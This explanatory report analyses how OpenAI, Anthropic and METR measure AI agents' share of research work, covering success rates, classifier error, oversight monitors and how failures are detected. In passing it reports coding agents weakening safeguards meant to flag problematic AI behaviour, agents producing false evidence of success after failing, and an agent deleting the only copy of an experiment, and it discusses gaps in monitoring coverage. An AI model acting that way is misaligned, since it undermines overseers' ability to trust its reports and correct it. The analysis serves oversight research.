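Some of this gap probably reflects real differences in difficulty. An agent that monitors a run reads a limited set of measurements and looks for familiar signs of trouble, such as a sudden rise in the error. Serving code must be fast and correct, work across many machines, and fit into a large body of existing software. A mistake in one part may appear only when the whole system is under load.

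Monitoring may also be easier to score well on, because most training runs are presumably healthy most of the time. If three-quarters of checks concern a healthy run, an agent that always reports "no problem" is right 75% of the time but catches no faults. OpenAI's classifier may well be strict enough to avoid this problem, but a success rate for monitoring is hard to interpret without the share of real faults that the agent caught.

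Another possible reason is that people intervene more when they care about the details. Few people would rewrite a status report, but a researcher who will have to maintain serving code may ask for a different design even though the first version works. The task then no longer counts as an unassisted success.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) says in its summary that agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks", but the 75% includes tasks that agents finished with help. If half of all successes in this category had help, agents would have completed 50% of the tasks, with or without help, and failed 50%.

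### The survey and the interviews

OpenAI also surveyed 101 of its researchers about how much they valued the agents. To have frontier agents for three months, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount, according to The Rundown AI, or 30% of its computing power, according to EconoTimes.

Someone who accepts the first trade would rather have six people with agents than ten without. If output were proportional to headcount, the agents would have to make each person at least 1.67 times as productive. That is a large effect, but the question was hypothetical. The answer also gives little indication of how independent the agents are, because a tool that needs constant supervision can still be worth several colleagues if it works quickly enough.

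The Rundown AI reports that the researchers were less complimentary in interviews, where they criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", meaning careless machine-made work, which here could include messy code or unsound analysis. These complaints resemble the findings of Kirgis and colleagues' two case studies, in which the agents succeeded at the engineering but showed poor judgment. They also suggest that some completed tasks leave the researcher with more work to do. If the researcher cleans up the code outside the session, the classifier may not detect it.

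In interviews, researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI sampled, but said Codex had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced by type of work, using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. According to the September report, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of that text in August, which suggests that researchers had delegated little planning until then. The fraction probably understates the agents' influence, since a decision to drop a project takes one sentence, while the code for one takes thousands of lines. Still, the finding fits with what the interviewees said about judgment.

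### Researchers may have changed what they delegate

Agents almost certainly got better, since newer models also improved on tests where the tasks stayed the same. It is harder to tell how much of the rise in unassisted success comes from that improvement. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents.

A change in the mix of tasks could nearly double a team's unassisted success rate even if its agents didn't improve. Suppose, using OpenAI's figures, that a team gives its agents only two kinds of task, monitoring and serving code, with success rates fixed at 79% and 25%. In March all of the tasks are serving code, so the agents succeed 25% of the time. By October 39% of the tasks are monitoring, and the average is 0.39 × 79% + 0.61 × 25% = 46%.

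The September report describes a real but less drastic change in this direction. In January, agents mostly produced research and infrastructure code. By August that category had grown, and OpenAI also saw notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs. EconoTimes reports that contributions to safety and alignment, counted in weeks of work, rose by 77% from January to September, partly because OpenAI hired new people and staff changed teams.

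Giving agents harder tasks can also hide their progress. People who come to trust an agent tend to give it harder work, and OpenAI says that higher-level and longer tasks became more common. Suppose an agent's success rate rises from 79% to 90% on easy tasks and from 25% to 40% on hard ones. If its users go from an even mix of the two to hard tasks only, their average success rate falls from 52% to 40%. Grouping tasks by how long they take a human partly solves this problem, but tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty. So the figures could overstate or understate how much the agents improved.

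Critics who use the same data face this difficulty too. Naam points out that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart would predict. But if researchers were handing over harder tasks during those months, the horizon would lag even if the agents were improving quickly.

The level of the internal horizon is also hard to compare with METR's. Fitting METR's type of curve to the two October figures gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours for unassisted success, compared with up to 27 hours on METR's tasks. Real work is messier than a benchmark, which explains part of the gap. Researchers may also add to it by interrupting agents that would have finished by themselves, which doesn't happen in METR's tests.

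### Fewer interruptions, bigger budgets and better briefs

The unassisted success rate can rise because people step in less often, even if the agents and tasks stay the same. If agents complete 50 of 100 tasks, 27 of them with help, the unassisted rate is 23%. If the researchers had not stepped in on 15 of those 27, and the agents had finished them anyway, the rate would have been 38%.

The Rundown AI reports that, at the busiest moment of a typical day, over two-thirds of researchers had four or more agents working at once. Someone with four agents has less time to watch each of them and may learn which interruptions were unnecessary. This gives some reason to think that researchers intervened less because they changed how they supervise. Such a change would save human effort without making the agents more capable.

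Researchers' agents also used more computing. The median researcher's daily use, valued at OpenAI's list prices, rose from more than $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. At the 90th percentile, it rose from more than $7,000 to $23,000. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI attributes the recent growth to factors including more activity, more expensive models, and changes to the models' behaviour and harnesses. Extra computing can replace a correction from a person, as Weston and colleagues found when they let Claude Opus 5.5 think for longer. The rise in success may therefore be partly due to changes in the harnesses and the extra computing.

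People also learn to write better instructions. A researcher who has seen an agent misread a data file three times will mention the problem in the next prompt. Like Fujimura's revisions between runs, that help does not count as an intervention.

### Errors in the classifier

The classifier's mistakes affect the trend in a less obvious way. Write s for the true rate of unassisted success, a for the probability that the classifier recognises such a success, and b for the probability that it wrongly records one. The measured rate is then

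m = a × s + b × (1 − s)

If a and b stay the same from month to month, m changes by (a − b) times the change in s, so constant errors make progress look slower than it is. With invented values of a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, a measured rise of 23 points would correspond to a true rise of about 33 points.

Errors that grow over time are a bigger concern. Newer agents may write more convincing summaries of work that contains a subtle mistake, and a classifier that relies on those summaries would then be wrong more often. If the true rate stayed at 16% and a stayed at 0.9, b would have to rise from about 10% to about 38% to produce the whole increase from 23% to 46%. A rise that large in b seems unlikely, although a smaller one could account for a few points of the increase.

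The estimates of human time may introduce a different error. If the classifier is given the whole session, it can overestimate how long a task would have taken a person when the agent struggled for a long time and got many error messages. Failed tasks would then tend to end up in the groups with longer estimated times, which would make long tasks look harder for agents than they are.

An agent can also do something harmful while successfully completing a task. EconoTimes mentions an October incident report in which OpenAI said that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A success rate based only on whether the agent did the assigned task would not reveal this.

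OpenAI says that its measurements are preliminary and that success rates are "complex to develop and validate". Outside experts could test the classifier by reading a random sample of sessions and judging the outcomes themselves, ideally without knowing each session's month or model.

Some evidence in the September report does not depend on the classifier. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours where researchers could get help with their experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal channel for technical support also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Agents were evidently replacing some of the help colleagues used to give researchers. People may have switched partly because agents answer at once, but they would presumably have gone back to the office hours if the answers had usually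 been wrong.

### Holding the task fixed

An experiment can avoid the problem of changes in what people delegate by giving everyone the same task. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active human time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. People working with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

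Because people were randomly assigned a model, a better choice of tasks can't explain the difference. The experiment also comes close to measuring how much human time a better agent saves, which is what a manager wants to know. But it can't be used to correct OpenAI's figures, because it compares two of Anthropic's models on a single task with a clear score, the kind of work agents do best. OpenAI could run a similar test by giving each new agent the same set of old research tasks, with the same people allowed to help.

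### The "automated research intern"

In its September report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal, set the previous autumn, of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

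Under this definition, someone other than the agent has to turn a research problem into a well-defined task, which is often the hardest part of the work, and a person directs the agent while it carries out the task. The definition sets no limit on how much direction the agent may receive and no minimum success rate, so an agent could meet it while needing help on most long tasks, which is roughly what the same report found.

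The phrase "a few days" also makes the agents sound more capable than their success rates indicate. The 35% estimate is for tasks that take a person at most one working day. Extending the curve through the two October figures gives an unassisted success rate of about 18% for tasks of two to four working days. This is a rough guess from only two points, but it suggests that agents would seldom complete such tasks alone.

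In March, Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026) described the goal as an "autonomous AI research intern", which would be a much stronger claim than automation under human direction. However, OpenAI may not have lowered its target, because Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, used the word "automated" when he announced the goal.

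Gear Live makes the more serious objection that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment. A company that wants investors and recruits has a reason to present its agents as capable. OpenAI's incentives are mixed, though. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay at about the same time as OpenAI's report, calling for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI's report also includes results that weaken its main claim, such as the finding about interventions. Both make deliberate exaggeration less likely, but the results still need an outside check.

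OpenAI and its critics partly agree on how to interpret its measures of agent use and coding as evidence about the pace of research. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than those measures would suggest, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time. It also says that people still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

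Narayanan, who worked on the two case studies of open-ended research, commented on Anthropic's index, which grades how much of the work AI leads. He argued that delegating a task is different from automating it, and that automating tasks is different from automating the whole process. He expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task, leaving them the essential but hard-to-formalise work between tasks. If he is right, the unassisted success rate could approach 100% while researchers stayed as busy as ever, because deciding what to ask for next would never appear in a session as a task.

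## Anthropic's records of who leads the work and how often people step in

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which Narayanan was commenting on, grades kinds of work rather than individual sessions. Anthropic has also counted how often people step in while using its coding agent, Claude Code, and has let METR examine some of its internal evidence. These records indicate that Claude now leads a substantial part of Anthropic's research work under supervision, but does none of it alone. They don't show how many corrections a hard task needs today, because the index doesn't count corrections and most counts of human input date from 2025.

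### From 15,000 tasks to one percentage

Anthropic published the index in September 2026. IT之家 describes four steps:

1. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents.
2. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 nodes, 378 of them at the finest level. To invent an example, "preparing training data" might be a broad node, with "removing duplicate documents" below it.
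3. Claude investigated how people did these tasks and how much AI contributed.
4. A separate Claude evaluator assigned automation levels from AL0 to AL5.

Turning such levels into a share of the work also requires deciding how much each node counts. If AI leads 60 of 100 nodes, but those 60 take up only 26% of people's working time, it leads 60% of the work when nodes count equally and 26% when they are weighted by time. Working time is the better weight, because it stops a long list of trivial jobs from dominating the result. But if the company keeps updating the hours, the time AI saves people lowers its measured share. Suppose people spend 50 hours a week on each of two kinds of work, then AI takes the lead in one and they need only ten hours to supervise it. AI leads half of the work by the old hours, but 10/60, or 17%, by the new ones.

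In August, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 ("collaborates") or above, and none was at AL5. At least 64% was therefore at AL3, where a person still makes the decisions.

Such a large rise in six months probably reflects real progress, but a scale with steps can exaggerate a change. A node adds nothing to the 26% at AL3 but its full weight at AL4, so a modest improvement in the agents could move many nodes into the total at once. The task list also comes from July, so if Anthropic used the same list for February, it left out any work that people had stopped doing between those months.

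A bigger weakness is that Claude judges its own contribution. Claude also relies on written records, which probably capture an agent's activity better than decisions researchers make in conversation, so its ratings would overstate AI's share. Staff could check the ratings by grading a random sample of nodes without seeing Claude's answers.

### What it means for Claude to lead

At AL4, Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request, but it may not have chosen the task. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the worry behind the index as a shift towards AI making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. Work can reach AL4 without that shift, for example if Claude leads the writing of tests for a program while a person decides what the program is for. So the 26% doesn't mean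 that Claude sets the direction for a quarter of Anthropic's research.

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the user made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject well, and their sessions succeeded more often. A low number of instructions can therefore reflect a knowledgeable user as well as a capable agent.

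The 26% is also a different kind of quantity from OpenAI's unassisted success rates.

| | Anthropic's 26% | OpenAI's 35% |
|---|---|---|
| What the classifier grades | A kind of work | A single task |
| What the percentage is a share of | AI research and development at the company | Four-to-eight-hour tasks that researchers gave to agents |
| Effect of a human correction | None, if AI still leads | The task no longer counts |
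| Month | August 2026 | October 2026 |

If an agent completed ten debugging tasks but needed one correction on each, debugging could be at AL4 and count in full towards Anthropic's figure, while the unassisted success rate would be zero. If researchers designed 90 experiments themselves and gave an agent ten easy ones, which it designed without help, the unassisted success rate would be 100%, but people would still lead the design of experiments. So either company could have the higher number without having the more independent agents.

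### A billion decisions and fifty transcripts

Anthropic published oversight figures with the index. One monitoring system checks each action before an agent carries it out and can block or adjust dangerous ones. It blocked about 0.002% of the more than one billion agent decisions from August that Anthropic analysed, or some 20,000 actions. IT之家 calculated the rate as one in 47,000.

A second system examines what agents have already done. It flags between 0.1% and 0.2% of all agent activity for further checks, which is about 100,000 transcripts a week. People read the 50 or so with the highest priority, or about one flagged transcript in 2,000.

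The figure of 50 a week doesn't measure how often Anthropic's agents need human help. These systems look for dangerous behaviour, so a harmless mistake, such as averaging the wrong column, would presumably pass. A program does the blocking and people read the transcripts only afterwards, so none of this counts as human intervention in the research. The figures also exclude the researchers' own corrections.

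The low rate of blocked actions is reassuring only if the monitor catches most of what it should. Reading the 50 most suspicious transcripts is a sensible way to find the worst cases, but it can't show how many the monitor missed. To estimate that, people would have to read a large random sample of transcripts, including unflagged ones. Even if 50 random transcripts were all fine, the true share of bad ones could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence.

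Software has to do most of this checking because people couldn't keep up. If each flagged transcript took half an hour to read, 100,000 of them would occupy 1,250 full-time employees for a week.

### Fewer inputs per session during 2025

Anthropic's best counts of human input come from its staff's use of Claude Code. In *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) compared 200,000 internal transcripts from February and August 2025. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a separate count for August to December.

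| Measure, for Anthropic staff | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Human turns per transcript | 6.2 (February 2025) | 4.1 (August 2025) |
| Longest chain of tool calls without human input | 9.8 (February 2025) | 21.2 (August 2025) |
| Interventions per session | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |

Anthropic must have used different units or samples for the first and third rows, so it would be wrong to report a single fall from 6.2 to 3.3. A human turn is any message from the user, presumably including the opening request, so there should be more turns than interventions. Yet in August there were 4.1 turns per transcript and 5.4 interventions per session.

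The fall within each row is probably real. In the first period, the estimated complexity of staff's tasks rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, so a shift to easier tasks doesn't explain it. In the second period, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. But averages per session can also fall when people split their work into more sessions. Someone who splits a job with six corrections into two sessions reduces the average from six to three while needing just as much help.

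People may also have interrupted agents that could have continued. Anthropic measured the length of Claude Code's turns, meaning how long it works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Among all interactive users, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic attributes part of it to growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements. It concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. That is plausible, although a turn may also be long because the agent is making no progress.

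In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who said they used Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work to it. Some took "fully delegate" to mean that the work needed no checking, while others allowed light oversight. Some respondents spent more time on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to debug and clean up its code. The answers were not anonymous, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

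Human effort can also move from the session to the review afterwards, which a count of interventions per session would not include. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic studied Claude Code users who had signed up after 19 September 2025, including outside customers. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

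Both changes could come from the same shift in strategy. A new user who reviews each action before it runs can refuse a bad one, and so rarely needs to interrupt. A user who approves everything in advance has to interrupt to stop anything. Suppose one person of each kind objects to three of 100 actions. The first refuses three requests, and the second interrupts three times. If refusals don't count as interruptions, the second person appears to step in more, although both object equally often.

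Anthropic also thinks that experienced users watch actively and have a better sense of when to step in. This may well be right, but the groups differ in more than experience. Someone with 750 sessions when Anthropic published the study in mid-February had averaged about five a day since September. Such heavy users probably set Claude harder tasks, and they may have supervised this way from the start. To isolate the effect of experience, Anthropic would need to follow the same people over time on equally difficult tasks.

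Requiring people to approve every action may do little to prevent mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve.

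Anthropic has since made automatic approval the default on most of its subscription plans. During the earlier study, people had to turn it on, so using it was a sign of trust or at least preference. Now it may only mean that someone never changed the settings. The 20% and 40% figures therefore can't serve as a baseline for current users.

### When Claude asks for help

Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for the stops in a sample of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns.

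| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical background it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostic data | 21% | Claude was taking too long, had got stuck or was doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
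| To get passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

About a third of interruptions supplied context or corrections, and some of those gave Claude facts it could not have known. In another 14%, people had what they needed or wanted to take over. Most interruptions therefore can't simply be counted as corrections of a mistake, and treating them all as failures would badly underestimate the agent.

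Claude's questions lead to both logistical interventions and research steering. Asking raises the count of interventions even when it prevents hours of wasted work, so an agent that guessed wrongly and kept going would look more independent. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and the rise in questions on harder tasks suggests that Claude has some sense of when it is uncertain. But Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

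Harder tasks bring more interruptions in Claude Code. Among customers who connect their own software to Claude, however, Anthropic found that people had some involvement in 87% of the agents' tool calls on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical when there are thousands of them, so a person may give more help overall on a hard task while seeing a smaller share of what the agent does.

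### METR's review of the staff survey

Anthropic chose, classified and published all of these figures itself. METR's reviews are the best evidence of how far to trust such self-measurement.

In May 2026, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research in any field. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

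Small surveys are especially weak evidence that something is rare. If 20 randomly chosen employees all said that a model could not do a certain job, up to 14% of the staff might still disagree, at 95% confidence. One miscounted answer would change the result by five percentage points.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It relied on other evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had also given METR non-public material, including the survey questions, details of follow-up with participants and some results of internal monitoring for faster research. A company's published evidence may not be enough to establish a correct conclusion, so outsiders may need private material to check it.

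### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a small METR team spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October, working the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

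METR used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities to estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

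Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the current acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If so, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast on the main estimate, or 1.3 times as fast on the lower one. Much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so the effect on more open-ended work is less certain.

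Globaia summarises METR as finding that the speedup in progress came mainly from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers saw "signs of life". This is broadly consistent with the index, in which Claude led 26% of the work and did none autonomously. But it doesn't confirm that figure, because METR's growth estimate measures benchmark results, not who did the work.

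Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That reason is believable, and METR was free to share its main conclusions and list the important evidence it could not discuss. But readers still have to trust METR's judgment of that evidence, and METR said much of it had several plausible interpretations.

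That judgment sometimes differs from the company's. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on the same day as the August report it covers. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outside opinion matters most in such borderline cases, where the company would otherwise both set the threshold and decide whether its models had crossed it.

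### Which figures companies could publish

Anthropic wants other developers to publish the same kinds of measurements it released in September, which also cover how it divides its computing power. Wheatley reports that Anthropic considers computing power one of the easiest inputs for outsiders to verify. This makes it useful for monitoring a company's priorities, but two laboratories could use equal amounts while giving their agents very different amounts of help. It is also an imperfect guide to priorities, because Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model. The share of computing power spent on safety research therefore doesn't show how much effort goes into it.

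Another proposal, from OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, is that laboratories set limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before it learns to act as an assistant. Laboratories would not cross these limits until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He also warned that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. An agent could therefore become much more independent while its pretraining loss stayed the same.

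Counts of output, by contrast, can overstate gains in research. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa at METR argues in a note that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents more than double what individual researchers achieve. That is a large gain, but readers might easily mistake the eightfold increase in code for an eightfold gain in research.

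Chan and colleagues recommend using several measures because no single one tracks automation perfectly. They would share some sensitive figures only with governments or outside auditors. This could reduce the problem METR had with redactions, provided several auditors saw the same evidence and could compare conclusions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to embed evaluators from more than one organisation, with access comparable to that of the company's internal risk assessors.

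Data on how researchers spend their time would show more about how much people help agents than the other measures Chan and colleagues propose. A company that recorded the hours people spent directing, correcting and reviewing agents could publish those hours for each kind of work, alongside that work's automation level.

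## How people notice that an agent is failing and when they step in

A supervisor may notice that an agent is failing when a test fails, a score stops improving, or the agent tries several similar repairs that don't work. The supervisor may also find the problem in the transcript, the record of what the agent wrote and did, or the agent may ask for help.

| Sign | What it catches | What it misses |
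|---|---|---|
| A test or milestone fails | Faults that someone foresaw and wrote a check for | Unforeseen faults, and damage outside the test |
| The score stops rising | An agent that has exhausted its current approach | A score that measures the wrong thing |
| The agent keeps trying similar repairs | A wrong diagnosis that the agent won't give up | A mistake that the agent builds on without trouble |
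| Someone reads the transcript | Unsound reasoning, ignored instructions, forbidden actions | Mistakes that look reasonable in a long record |
| The agent asks for help | Information that the agent knows it lacks | Mistakes that the agent hasn't noticed |

### Why failed tests come late

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed runs by seven models from 2025 on command-line tasks. In each run, annotators marked the error that decided the outcome, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. These came at median steps 7, 12 and 16 respectively, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. By the time trouble was visible, the typical agent could no longer save the run by itself, although a person might still have rescued it.

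In one run, the agent's command to enter a project folder failed at step 2 without printing an error. The agent built an entire website in the wrong folder and saw the first error message at step 23. Checking the current folder after step 2 would have caught the mistake before the agent started building, but someone would have had to think of doing that.

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that 84% of failed coding and computer-use runs ended on a step that looked correct. Agents that noticed a mistake usually did so because of an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake only about one time in seven.

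Good tests can make up for an agent's failure to notice its own mistakes. Software agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes in their own reasoning, but still solved the task in 72% of the runs with a mistake, because failing tests exposed the fault. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved the task in only 19% of such runs, because their environment rarely showed whether a repair had worked. The samples are small, so Rahman and colleagues treat these contrasts as evidence of the direction of the differences, not their size.

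Tests also miss damage they weren't written to detect. One agent deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment to free disk space, but the run still counted as solved.

Some teams have a person check the work after each stage. In *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (2026), an agent looks for improvements to advertising models in five stages, and an engineer can approve, change or end the work after each one. This limits how far a mistake can spread if the engineer can spot it in that stage's output.

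### When the score stops rising

A plateau is easy to see, but the agent may still get past it on its own. Single runs in *EdgeBench* sometimes stalled for hours before a breakthrough. The clearest example of a person ending a plateau is in Prolific's *When does autoresearch need a human?* (May 2026). Prolific, a company that recruits people for studies, had Claude Opus 4.7 search for better ways to train a small language model on pairs of answers in which the preferred answer was marked. The score was the share of new pairs for which the trained model chose the preferred answer. An untrained model scores 0.500 by definition.

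The agent had slots for 50 experiments and ran 45 over about eight hours. It reached 0.508 once, could not reproduce the result, and finished at 0.492. After ten experiments, it had written that it should try other directions, including LoRA (training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model), but it never did.

A researcher then opened a conversation with the same model and asked it to review the experiments and propose something new. Within minutes it suggested LoRA and a cleaner subset of the training data. The combination scored 0.628, and a larger version scored 0.648. The researcher spent about five minutes on this and did not suggest any methods.

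The result fits the Pando log, in which Zhong and colleagues ended a plateau by asking for more radical approaches. But Prolific ran the search only once and describes it as a case study. The model also started afresh in different software for the conversation, so the person's request may not explain the whole improvement. A fairer comparison would include a run that received the same request automatically.

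*RSI-Master* (2026) compares two runs of an agent trying to improve a model's score on AIME 2025, a 30-problem mathematics contest. In one, an expert advised the agent during planning, at its sixth experiment, while the original run continued without advice. The advised run reached 26.67% within 1.65 hours, and the original stayed at 23.33% through 12 hours. Those scores correspond to eight and seven correct answers, so the advice may have made no real difference.

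### When the agent keeps repairing the same thing

A long repair attempt is a more specific warning than a score that has stopped improving. In *Failure as a Process*, successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps and failed ones took 12. Agents that kept repairing the wrong problem accounted for 24% of the failed runs but 39% of the steps wasted after recovery had become impossible. Agents that repeated the same approach accounted for another 29% of those wasted steps.

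A supervisor who stepped in after ten steps of unsuccessful repair would probably prevent much of this, but would also interrupt some agents working on faults that take longer to fix. Stepping in at the first error would be worse, because 71% of the successful runs contained at least one error that the agent corrected.

In 15% of the failed runs, the agent stopped trying and spent most of its remaining steps producing false evidence of success. Counting repairs would not reveal this behavior.

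### Finding the step that caused a failure

After a run fails, someone has to find out where it went wrong before they can restart it or give useful advice. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) was the first substantial study of how to automate this. It covers 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, experts named the agent responsible and the decisive step, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best automated methods identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of failures and the decisive step in 14.2%. Labelling the failures took three experts a total of 84 hours, almost half an hour per failure, and they were unsure of 15–30% of their labels.

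Later studies used longer runs and newer models. Rahman and colleagues asked six models to find the first mistake in each failed run. The best model for each type of task found the exact step in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the mistake in about half of the software runs, which may be close enough for a person who plans to read that part of the transcript anyway. It found the exact step in 63% of short scientific analyses, which averaged ten steps.

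The models were also unreliable at judging whether a run had failed at all. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the faulty software runs, but about two in five of the runs it flagged were correct, which would waste a supervisor's time. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32%, so a supervisor relying on it would miss most of the failures.

Specialised training on labelled runs enabled Scout, a small model from Rahman and colleagues, to locate mistakes better than the much larger general models. When Scout chose the best of several attempts at each task, the success rate on a benchmark of terminal tasks rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. Such a selector can replace a person who compares attempts, but it doesn't repair them.

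*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well methods could find the step that caused a failure, using 1,140 failed runs. In the median run, 48 more steps followed that step. The best method found the exact step 24.1% of the time, though it used a fairly small model and a stronger one might do better. When two people labelled the same run, they chose the same step in only 40.3% of cases, and in 38.1% they chose steps more than 20 apart. This disagreement suggests that models score low partly because the question has no single answer.

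The scores can also be too high. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that they partly reflect where the labelled mistakes tend to fall. If most come early, a program that always guesses an early step will score well without reading anything.

### Restarting the agent to find where it lost the task

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, avoided labels altogether. They took failed runs of a coding agent, restored the computer to its exact state after a given step, and let the agent continue many times from there. The share of continuations that succeed estimates V(t), the agent's chance of success after step t. The loss at a step is then

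V(t − 1) − V(t)

and the step with the largest loss is the decisive one. In one run, the chance fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32 when the agent searched for a file and turned to the wrong part of the program. Nothing about the search looked like an error.

The researchers measured 47 failed runs in this way and asked four OpenAI models to mark the first mistake in each. At 66% of the marked steps, the agent's chance of success didn't fall. The models identified the decisive step in only 7 of 188 answers. The two newest models also found a "mistake" in eight of ten successful runs, while a human annotator marked one in only one of those ten. The researchers also tested ten human labels, and at five of them the agent's chance of success had not fallen.

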